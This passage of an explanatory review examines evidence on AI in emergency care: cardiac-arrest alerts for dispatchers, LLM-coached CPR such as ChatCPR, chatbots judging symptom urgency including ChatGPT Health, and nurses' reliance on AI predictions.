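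The trial was also unlikely to detect a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, based on their earlier study of recorded calls. But the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help, so even perfect use of the alerts could not have produced a 10-point improvement.

The timing is better evidence that the alerts changed little. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden.

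The model detected 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests among all the calls it processed, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. The dispatchers' rate is lower than in the table because this count includes arrests that the model missed and calls that the trial excluded. The system failed to process a quarter of all emergency calls during the trial because its servers could not handle the load.

### Why dispatchers did not act on correct alerts

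In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognise the cardiac arrest despite a correct AI alert. These are clear cases of underreliance, but nobody interviewed the dispatchers about them, so the explanations are informed guesses.

The likeliest is that most alerts were false. Fewer than 1% of the calls concerned a cardiac arrest, so even a small error rate on the other calls produced far more false alerts than true ones. The model wrongly flagged 2.6% of the 167,939 calls that were not about an arrest, which is about 4,370 calls. It correctly flagged about 943 arrests. The chance that a given alert was right was therefore:

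$$\frac{943}{943 + 4{,}370} \approx 0.18$$

A dispatcher who doubted every alert would have been right more than four times out of five. Dispatchers' trust in the alerts may therefore have been quite well calibrated, even though some patients missed an early diagnosis because of how dispatchers relied on them.

An alert can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong, because missing an arrest can be fatal, while a false alarm ties up an ambulance. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. This would have increased the number of ambulances sent by 2.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances the city can spare.

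The trial's protocol described only two reactions to an alert, ignoring it or sending the full response. When an alert has an 18% chance of being right, a step in between seems more sensible, such as asking the caller again whether the patient is breathing normally.

The dispatchers also had little information to help them decide which alerts to believe. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool did not explain its predictions. Blomberg and colleagues describe an alert that appeared once the probability passed the threshold, and do not mention showing dispatchers the probability. If dispatchers saw only the alert, a near-certain arrest would have looked the same as a borderline case. *To explain or not to explain?* also uses the Copenhagen system as a case study on whether such tools should give reasons. But reading reasons takes time,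 and the dispatcher is already talking to a frightened caller.

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have given dispatchers more training and that the model needed to produce fewer false alerts. More training could make dispatchers more likely to follow false alerts as well as correct ones. The trial cannot show how large that problem would be, because its main analysis excluded false alerts. The paper does not report whether dispatchers sent more unnecessary ambulances when they saw a false alert than when it was hidden from them.

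### Dispatch systems since the Copenhagen trial

A later randomised trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, had slightly better results on a different task. Its tool gave staff risk scores to help them decide which of several low-priority patients should get an ambulance first when there were too few ambulances. The researchers judged each choice by the patients' National Early Warning Score, which combines vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. Staff chose the patient with the highest early warning score 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it.

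The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 1.63, so the result only just reached significance. The estimated odds ratio would have been 1.56 if staff had followed every recommendation. As in Copenhagen, people got less benefit from the tool than they could have, but here they did get some. The task may explain the difference. These patients waited about half an hour for an ambulance, so staff had time to consider a score, and they had to rank the patients anyway. A cardiac arrest alert, by contrast, interrupts a conversation and suggests that the dispatcher has missed something.

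Research on recognising arrests has otherwise moved slowly. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from July 2026, found only three studies on recognition and emergency response. *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* describes commercial systems, still under investigation, that listen to calls alongside the dispatcher and suggest questions the dispatcher may have missed. This approach is closer to the middle course that the Copenhagen protocol lacked. However, the evaluation cited in the paper was retrospective, so it could not show how dispatchers would respond to the suggestions.

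Emergency services have begun using and testing AI before better evidence is available. In a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents wanted AI to be used first for routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

Seattle's fire department analysed medical 911 calls with AI for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). A 2019 memo had warned that callers' accents, disabilities and race could bias such a system. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), the department did not address the warning before it began using AI on live calls in 2023, and experts have called for it to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete.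 The concern about accents applies to any model that works from speech. If a model recognises some callers' speech less accurately, its alerts will be less reliable for them, and dispatchers cannot easily tell. The Copenhagen paper gives no accuracy figures by accent or first language.

### From voice assistants to ChatCPR

Dispatchers have coached callers through CPR since 1981, according to the Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor*. TechTarget's *AI Voice Assistants Insufficient for Layperson CPR Instructions* reports that in 2023, researchers from Mass General Brigham and two other institutions asked voice assistants for CPR instructions and often got inconsistent or irrelevant answers.

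The first LLM chatbots did not give much better advice on resuscitation. In May 2023, Birkun and Gautam asked Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard 20 times each what to do if someone is not breathing (*Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Chatbots Fail to Generate Guideline-Consistent Content on Resuscitation*, 2023). On average, about one answer in ten fully met a given item on the researchers' checklist. More than half of Bard's answers included plausible-sounding nonsense.

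Later, Birkun had Bing play the dispatcher. The review *Large Language Models in Cardiology* reports that Bing failed to ask for the address in five of the ten conversations in which the caller was unsure whether the victim was breathing. ChatGPT also failed to ask for the address in P15's call about the bleeding mannequin.

The same review describes a study in which laypeople and health professionals rated ChatGPT-3.5's answers to questions about cardiac arrest. Laypeople gave them 4.6 out of 5 for overall value and professionals gave them 4.0. Laypeople also gave them higher ratings for comprehensiveness, probably because they did not know what was missing.

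*Generative artificial intelligence as a source of advice on resuscitation* (Birkun, 2025) reviews 19 studies of AI advice on CPR and first aid for laypeople. Seventeen found flaws. Eleven reported incomplete instructions, eleven reported inaccurate ones, and seven reported unnecessary guidance that was irrelevant or possibly harmful. These figures count studies with at least one such problem, so they do not show how often a user would get bad advice. The review covers publications only up to 2025, and many of these are presumably about models that have since been replaced. Birkun led four of the 19 studies and discloses this.

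The strongest evidence that AI instructions have improved is a study of ChatCPR, which its developers published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in May 2026. They first tested six families of general-purpose models on simulated emergencies, with patients from toddlers to elderly people. A checklist based on CPR guidelines separated basic steps, such as where to press and how fast, from more advanced ones, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The models averaged 90% on the basic steps and 70% on the advanced ones. According to UC San Diego, scores on the basic steps ranged from 79% for Gemini to 97% for Grok and Claude, and scores on the advanced steps ranged from 61% for Llama to 75% for ChatGPT.

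The developers then built ChatCPR from dispatcher training materials and revised it repeatedly to fix particular failures. It scored 100% on both sets of steps in the simulated emergencies. For a harder test, they took 12 recordings of real 911 calls in which a dispatcher had given CPR instructions, and scored ChatCPR's instructions against the dispatcher's:

| Checklist | Dispatchers | ChatCPR |
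|---|---|---|
| Basic steps | 85% | 100% |
| Full list for the most effective CPR | 63% | 99% |

ChatCPR did better than the dispatcher in every comparison, most clearly in assessing the patient and in explaining how deep and fast to press and when to release the chest.

### What the ChatCPR scores measure

Nobody performed CPR in response to ChatCPR in these tests, so the scores measure only its instructions and do not show how well a caller would have followed them.

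The dispatchers also had a harder job because they were speaking to real callers while handling other tasks. ChatCPR did not have to calm anyone down or deal with a caller who had misunderstood its last instruction. Desai, Ayers and Horvat (2026) explain in *ChatCPR*, an interview with three of the developers, that they compared the dispatchers' words with what ChatCPR would have said. In a live call, the caller would have been responding to ChatCPR's instructions, so the conversation could have gone differently.

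Twelve calls are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If ChatCPR missed a basic step in 22% of calls, it would still have about a 5% chance of handling all 12 without a mistake, since 0.78 to the twelfth power is about 0.05. The result fits a true failure rate anywhere from zero to about one call in five. This range also assumes that the 12 publicly available recordings are typical of 911 calls, which they may not be.

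A checklist also rewards completeness, but complete instructions take longer to say. A dispatcher who leaves out the advice on releasing the chest between compressions loses a point but may get the caller pressing sooner. Some of the 36-point gap on the full list probably reflects steps that busy dispatchers forgot, and some may reflect steps they were right to postpone. The scores can't separate the two. Measuring the time to the first compression would help, but that requires someone to perform compressions.

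### From a correct instruction to a correct compression

Simulations with human dispatchers show that bystanders can struggle to carry out instructions accurately. The guidelines call for compressions 50 to 60 mm deep, at 100 to 120 per minute. In *Cognitive limitations in depth estimation for dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 100 adults in Seoul to press a mannequin's chest to a depth of 50 mm. None had trained in CPR within the past two years, and 85 had never trained. Their compressions averaged 44.5 mm, and only 35 people came within 5 mm of the target.

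Kim and colleagues asked 100 participants to draw a 50 mm line before they pressed on a mannequin, and only 25 came within 5 mm. The researchers then showed everyone a printed line of the right length and had them press again. The average depth rose to 44.7 mm, which is no real improvement. An instruction to press "at least 5 centimetres" is therefore correct but of limited use to many callers. The participants made only five compressions each time, in a calm room, so the study did not test tiredness or panic, which could make the results worse.

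Caplliure-Llopis and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They had six untrained volunteers in the Valencia region of Spain call 112 from home for help with a mannequin that stood in for a cardiac arrest patient. The dispatchers on duty did not know the calls were simulated.

| Instruction | Dispatchers who gave it | Callers who did it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Lay the patient on their back | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
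| Interlock hands on the centre of the chest | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Press 100 to 120 times a minute | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Press 5 to 6 cm deep | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Stay on the line until help arrives | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The six callers did well on instructions that need no skill or judgement and badly on those that involve a precise force or rhythm. The sample is too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but the pattern agrees with the Seoul results. CPR began between 1 minute 30 seconds and 5 minutes 25 seconds into the call. In the slowest call, the dispatcher recognised the arrest within a minute and a half but compressions took about four more minutes to start, so a faster alert would have done little for that patient.

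A rough calculation shows which step loses the most. In the Copenhagen group with alerts, dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests and began CPR instructions in 69.6% of those. Suppose that 35% of the instructed callers then press to about the right depth, as in Seoul:

$$0.931 \times 0.696 \times 0.35 \approx 0.23$$

About 23% of the patients would get compressions of roughly the right depth from a caller following instructions. Perfect recognition of cardiac arrest would raise this to only 24%, but doubling the share of callers who press to the right depth would raise it to 45%.

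The calculation combines data from two countries and a mannequin, and it overstates the problem. Compressions of 44 mm are far better than none. About a quarter of the Copenhagen callers were health care workers, so some did not need instructions, and a few callers could not reach the patient. Still, the calculation suggests that for calls like these, improving compressions would help more than improving recognition.

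It also suggests that trust is not the main obstacle, since the callers in Valencia followed the instructions they could. Trusting the dispatcher more, whether human or AI, would not help such callers judge whether they were compressing the chest by 5 cm.

### Simpler scripts

Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR*, tested whether fewer and simpler instructions help. They randomly assigned 42 Thai students with no CPR training to one of two scripts, which a human dispatcher read to them. The standard national script had 21 steps, while the simplified one had 16 short commands, each for a single action, and some added encouragement.

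| Measure | Standard script (21 people) | Simplified script (21 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to recognise the arrest | 74 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Median time to first compression | 260 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Median mental effort (1 to 9) | 6 | 4 |
| Chest fully released between compressions | 4 | 9 |
| Compressions at 100 to 120 per minute | 2 | 1 |
| Compressions at least 5 cm deep | 0 | 0 |

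Only the improvements in recognition time and mental effort were statistically significant. The first compression came more than a minute sooner with the simplified script, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. Some of the time was saved because the simplified script skipped some safety questions and did not verify the address, which someone has to do on a real call.

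None of the 42 students pressed deep enough. The simplified script made the task feel easier but did not make the compressions deeper. This was partly due to poor technique. Many students knelt too close to the mannequin or put their hands too low on the chest, and a dispatcher cannot correct these mistakes without seeing them.

Different wording may help bystanders compress the chest deeply enough. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which "push as hard as you can" produced better compressions than a target in centimetres. They also cite evidence that untrained people tend to press too lightly even when told to push hard, and that injuries from compressions are rarely fatal. Telling bystanders to push as hard as they can could therefore be better for the patient than giving them a target depth, although it might score lower on a checklist that requires the depth in centimetres.

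Tippayanate and colleagues also noticed that most students stopped pressing when the dispatcher briefly stopped talking, and that they waited for confirmation before acting. An LLM that speaks could therefore interrupt compressions if it pauses to process the caller's last words, or if it is designed to wait for an answer to every question, as ChatGPT was prompted to do in the bleeding experiment. Steady counting or a metronome would fill the silence. A review of 31 studies, summarised by the Red Cross, covers 11 kinds of addition to standard dispatcher instructions, including metronomes, simpler wording and encouragement.

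### Measured feedback on compressions

Someone who cannot judge a compression depth of 5 cm could use a feedback device, which measures the depth and rate of compressions and indicates what to change. Preuss, Röhrig and colleagues tested such a device in a randomised simulation and found that it improved CPR both by day and at night (*Using an audiovisual feedback device improves cardiopulmonary resuscitation performance*, 2025).

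The size of the benefit for bystanders is less clear, because much of this research concerns professionals and students. In *The effect of a novel wearable feedback device on cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*, medical students who trained with real-time feedback pressed to an average of 57.0 mm, against 53.5 mm after traditional training, both within the recommended range. The traditional group was already pressing 9 mm deeper than the untrained adults in Seoul, so the trial is little guide to how much a device would help someone who starts out pressing too shallowly. *The influence of real-time feedback on the quality of resuscitation* included bystanders as well as trainee paramedics and emergency physicians, but its conclusion is about using feedback in training.

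The device also has to be there when someone collapses, as a smartwatch might be. *Simulation-based feedback systems in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*, a review, describes a 2019 study in Taiwan in which emergency department staff pressed deeper and kept closer to the recommended rate when a smartwatch gave them feedback. If this worked for untrained people, an AI dispatcher could use the watch's measurements to say "press harder" only when the caller was pressing too lightly.

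Callers could also use video, since most have a camera in their hand. Kim and colleagues warn that switching from an audio call to video can be difficult and that judging CPR quality by eye is unreliable. A lone rescuer must also position the phone before starting compressions. *Feasibility of video-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation when the lay responder is alone* (Bánfai, Betlehem and colleagues, 2025) reports a small crossover trial of that situation.

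There is still very little evidence on what people do when an LLM coaches them through CPR. Only one of the 19 studies in Birkun's review tested spoken conversation with an AI. *Artificial intelligence as a virtual dispatcher* (Bánfai, Betlehem and Bánfai-Csonka, September 2025) addressed AI support for lay responders in simulated cardiac arrests. No trial from 2026 appears to have measured chest compressions by people following an LLM's instructions.

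ChatCPR's developers want trials with real callers that measure how soon compressions start and whether more patients survive. They also want to know how panicked people use an AI coach when there is background noise or someone is crying. They hope a bystander will one day be able to ask their phone's assistant for help with CPR and get coaching immediately. The assistant would also have to make sure someone had called an ambulance.

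## Laypeople asking a chatbot whether a case is an emergency

Some people now ask a chatbot whether they may be facing an emergency before deciding whether to phone a dispatcher. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite survey evidence that one in six American adults consults a chatbot for health information at least once a month.

Two studies published in February 2026 found different problems with asking a chatbot whether a case is an emergency. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, LLMs nearly always named a relevant illness when given the whole case, but most people using the same LLMs did not name one. In the other study, ChatGPT Health, the consumer health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026, usually advised simulated patients with a dangerous asthma attack to see a doctor within a day or two.

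### Judging urgency with and without an LLM

Bean and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two medical scenarios and responded as if the problem had come up at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on how urgent each was. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) and included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

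Participants chose among self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that led to their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

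| Outcome | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right urgency | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right urgency | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

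The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with an LLM (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). None of the LLM groups differed significantly from the control group in judging urgency. About 43% of all urgency responses were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

The largest drop in accuracy, from about 95% to under 35%, was in naming a condition. In an emergency it matters more to know how soon to get help, and the models got this right only 56.3% of the time even with the full scenario. A participant who passed on every detail and followed the model's advice would therefore still have chosen wrongly more than 40% of the time. On this question, Llama 3's advantage over the people using it was not statistically significant.

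All wrong choices also count equally in the accuracy figures. Someone who called an ambulance when they should have gone to the emergency department scored no better than someone who stayed at home, so the 43% does not show how many emergencies people would have missed.

### Where the information went missing

Information was lost when participants described the case to the model, and more was lost when they used its replies. Averaged over the three models, the model named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 69% when talking to a participant. Participants named a relevant condition in under 35% of their final answers.

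To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, participants gave only part of the necessary information in their first message. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, and the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, details that could have pointed to the answer.

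Another possible cause of some of the first loss is the way the models were questioned. When testing the models alone, the researchers explicitly asked them to name conditions, but participants could ask whatever they liked. Several mainly asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, but a doctor would have asked the first participant how it began. The advice to lie down was dangerous even without that detail, because the doctors also listed meningitis as a possible cause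 in this scenario.

Participants then had to choose among the model's suggestions, which averaged 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of these, 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen from the model's suggestions at random.

A rough calculation shows how much they missed. Even if every correct final answer came from a conversation in which the model had mentioned a relevant condition, the share of those conversations that ended with a correct answer would be at most:

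$$\frac{0.345}{0.686} \approx 0.50$$

At least half the time, then, participants who had a relevant condition on the screen did not include one in their answer. Some may have noticed it and rejected it. That would count as underreliance in the terms used for other kinds of AI advice, but it is an unusual kind because the same reply often contained wrong suggestions too.

A few participants explained their choices in ways that bear on trust. One wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident", judging its confidence by its tone. Another held back some symptoms and used them later to check the model's suggestions, which is a sensible way to calibrate trust but takes time that a person in an emergency may not have.

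Participants were more confident in their answers when they were right, so they had some sense of how well they were doing. Yet the GPT-4o group was more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical purposes, although it did worse at naming conditions and no better at judging urgency. As in the bleeding experiment, a favourable opinion of the AI did not indicate that it had helped. The Llama 3 and Command R+ groups did not differ from the control group in their willingness to recommend LLMs.

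### How researchers tested ChatGPT Health

The second study had no human users. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 cases, each in two versions, one with measurements such as pulse and laboratory results and one without. Three doctors independently used clinical guidelines to rate the urgency on four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Their ratings agreed closely. For half of the cases, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

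The researchers then made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and gender, adding or leaving out a misleading comment about how serious the problem was, and adding or leaving out an obstacle to getting care. They entered the resulting 960 prompts between 9 and 11 January 2026, within days of the launch. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, the model behind ChatGPT Health at the time was a version of GPT-5 mini. In each prompt, they asked for a short explanation, one letter for the level of urgency and a confidence percentage, and told the AI to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

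ChatGPT Health rated emergencies as less urgent than they were in 33 of 64 responses, or 51.6%. All 64 came from just two illnesses. One was an asthma attack that was getting worse, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. After a reviewer questioned this small number, the researchers added four textbook emergencies:

| Emergency | Missed, with measurements | Missed, without measurements |
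|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Across all six illnesses, ChatGPT Health missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. The researchers ran the extra cases more than two weeks after the others, so OpenAI may have updated the model in between. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often real users would get bad advice, since both depend on which illnesses the researchers picked. ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but had trouble when the danger lay in how the illness would progress. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, similarly told OPB in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the problems came in scenarios with an "element of time".

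The wrong answers were calmly worded. In the asthma case, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. Blood oxygen and peak flow (how fast a person can breathe out) were low, and carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which suggests that the lungs are starting to fail. ChatGPT Health replied to one variant of the case that "it doesn't appear immediately life-threatening" because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the ketoacidosis case, it correctly identified early or mild ketoacidosis but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although even mild ketoacidosis needs emergency treatment.

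The chatbot's stated confidence was only slightly higher when it judged the urgency correctly (79.3% on average) than when it was wrong (76.1%). Among variants of the same case, higher confidence was not associated with better answers.

ChatGPT Health also recommended something more urgent 64.8% of the time when staying at home was the right answer. Misleading comments made little difference when the urgency was clear, but in borderline cases they raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%.

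The AI also responded inconsistently to prompts about suicidal thoughts. An alert directing people to crisis support appeared in only 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario where the patient had a method in mind, the alert appeared all 16 times when the prompt left out laboratory results and never when it included them.

### Objections from OpenAI and other researchers

According to OPB, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the test did not reflect how people really use ChatGPT and that the Oxford study had used an older version with problems the company has since partly corrected. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). The disclaimer is a weak defence, because people worried about symptoms will ask about urgency anyway.

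The objection about realistic use is stronger. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 vignettes (short written cases) to six other leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied whether the message used the original wording or sounded like a patient, and whether the model had to answer with a letter or could answer freely. These are the shares of responses that rated the asthma and ketoacidosis cases as less than an emergency:

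| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The rate tripled between the best and worst formats, although the medical facts stayed the same. These figures come from only one of the 16 variants of each vignette, so they are not directly comparable with the 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region.

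Most of the free-text misses were less alarming than they look. When the ketoacidosis case included no measurements, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The scoring counted only the main recommendation, so this advice could be placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. About 60% of all free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. In normal use, the patient would reply and the model could change its advice.

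Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question whether the asthma case was an emergency. The doctor who checked their scoring did not think it was, but that is one doctor's opinion against that of the three who had rated the original cases. The doubt is more reasonable for the version without measurements, which gives no sign of rising carbon dioxide. When the six models answered the original prompt for the version with measurements, they chose the emergency department all 12 times. ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in that version in 13 of 16 responses under the same rules, so the letter format cannot fully explain its failures.

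Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test probably understates the problem, because real patients give less complete information than a doctor's summary does. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real patients can answer follow-up questions. Bean and colleagues' transcripts give some support to both views. Some participants supplied missing symptoms when the model asked, but nine of the 16 who began with too little information never added any.

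### When following the AI would help and when it would hurt

Avoiding the two failures requires opposite behaviour from users. Many of Bean and colleagues' participants would have been better at naming the condition if they had given the model the whole scenario and adopted its answer, but a person with the asthma attack would have needed to overrule ChatGPT Health. Raising everyone's trust in chatbots would help the first group and harm the second, and people cannot tell from a calm, fluent reply which group they are in.

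The Oxford models often misjudged urgency even when given all the facts, and ChatGPT Health sometimes had the right diagnosis but misjudged how soon to act. Frightened people most need to know how long a patient can wait, but in both studies the models were worse at judging this than at naming the illness.

To reduce the loss of information, a chatbot could ask about the few symptoms that would change its advice, then state one clear course of action before listing possible conditions. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such changes with real users. Correcting wrong judgements about urgency requires a better model or better instructions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried an instruction to reason like a clinician and to consider how serious a condition is separately from how soon someone must see the patient. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy across the vignettes,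 the highest score in their paper, though they ran this test only once.

Ramaswamy and colleagues did not ask laypeople to judge the same cases, so nobody knows whether ChatGPT Health would have made people's decisions about asthma worse. In the Oxford experiment, people without an LLM also underestimated urgency. A chatbot that misses most of these asthma attacks could still help if people would otherwise wait even longer, but it would do harm if it talked someone out of going to hospital.

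### Tests of newer models

Researchers have run many tests of how well newer models judge urgency, but without members of the public. In late November 2026, *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) still called the Oxford experiment the largest user study of its kind. Nobody appears to have repeated it with the models people use now.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight companies on 112 psychiatric cases. The models missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Of all their errors, 97% rated the case as more urgent than it was. In four comparisons of an older and a newer model from the same family, the newer model recognised a larger share of emergencies in two, the same share in one and a smaller share in one.

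The misses resembled ChatGPT Health's asthma answers. The models often detected that the person was getting much worse but chose a less urgent level because a classic sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. They rated their confidence as high in all 23 misses.

Two more recent studies come closer to a real conversation. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluates two triage tools, one built on GPT-5.2 and the other partly on the older GPT-4o, with an LLM playing the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses four scripted conversations that open with incomplete, misspelled and harmless-sounding messages and reveal the danger gradually. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests still newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, but on written cases.

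Simulated patients are a poor substitute for human participants. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with LLMs, the simulated patients chose the right urgency 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results. Their scores for naming conditions were also unrelated to those of the human participants, so they did not show which scenarios people would find hard. Better models may well have narrowed the gap since 2024, particularly if they ask better questions, but only an experiment with people can measure by how much.

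### None of these tests put people under pressure

Bean and colleagues deliberately left out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. Participants had the symptoms in front of them in writing and could send as many messages as they liked. The ChatGPT Health test allowed only one message, but there was no time pressure to write it or act on the answer. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' test, the typical message contained every relevant fact and was 564 words long, which would take about 14 minutes to type at 40 words a minute.

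Time pressure would probably make people leave out more symptoms and read the reply less carefully. It might also make them skip the chatbot. A reviewer of the ChatGPT Health paper argued that people in a true emergency are more likely to call 911. That seems right for a stroke or a severe allergic reaction, which ChatGPT Health recognised every time. But a patient whose asthma attack has been building for 12 hours has time to ask a chatbot and may not yet realise they need an ambulance.

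## Nurses shown right and wrong predictions of patient emergencies

Hospital nurses also judge how urgently a patient needs help, but unlike people at home, they have training, vital signs and laboratory results. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how an AI's prediction changes that judgement. Accurate predictions made participants considerably better at telling emergencies from other cases. The most misleading predictions worsened their judgement by more than accurate ones improved it, and participants often mistook emergencies for safe cases and vice versa.

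In Copenhagen, by contrast, AI alerts barely changed what dispatchers did. The nursing participants may have been easier to sway because they only had to give a rating, whereas a dispatcher who acted on an alert had to send an ambulance, and most alerts were false.

### Ten patients and four displays

The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that they monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each of ten patients was to need urgent care. The three researchers explain in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that the patients were real past intensive care cases.

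Every display showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions:

- the patient's data with no help from AI
- the data plus the AI's predicted chance of an emergency, a percentage shown as a solid red bar
- the data plus AI annotations that highlighted what was relevant to the patient's condition
- the data plus both the prediction and the annotations

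Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others. The ratings therefore show participants' reliance on the AI, not their trust in it.

### What a loss of more than 100% means

When the predictions were most correct, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI, and when the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. These figures cannot refer to the share of patients judged correctly, since no share can fall by more than 100%. The researchers measured the change in concern against how well participants distinguished emergency patients from the others without AI. The most natural reading is that they divided the change by the gap between the average ratings of the two kinds of patient:

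$$\text{change} = \pm\,\frac{\text{rating with AI} - \text{rating without AI}}{\text{gap between the two kinds of patient without AI}} \times 100\%$$

The sign is plus for an emergency patient, who should cause more concern, and minus for anyone else.

In an invented example of the scoring, participants without AI rate emergency patients 7 on average and other patients 4, a gap of 3 points. They give a 7 to one emergency patient whose heart rate has been rising slowly for hours.

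- The AI correctly predicts a 95% chance of an emergency, and the rating rises to 8.5. The change is 1.5 ÷ 3, a gain of 50%.
- The AI wrongly predicts a 15% chance, and the rating falls to 3.7. The change is −3.3 ÷ 3, a loss of 110%.

After seeing the wrong prediction, nurses are slightly less concerned about a patient in danger than about the average patient who is not in danger. A nurse who visited the most worrying patients first would get to the patient in danger late.

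The size of the gain or loss in points depends on the real gap, which neither the researchers' article nor the university's account gives. The same percentages would mean the following for three possible gaps:

| Gap without AI | Gain with the most accurate predictions | Loss with the most misleading predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.1 to 1.3 points | 1.9 to 2.4 points |
| 3 points | 1.6 to 2.0 points | 2.9 to 3.6 points |
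| 4 points | 2.1 to 2.7 points | 3.8 to 4.8 points |

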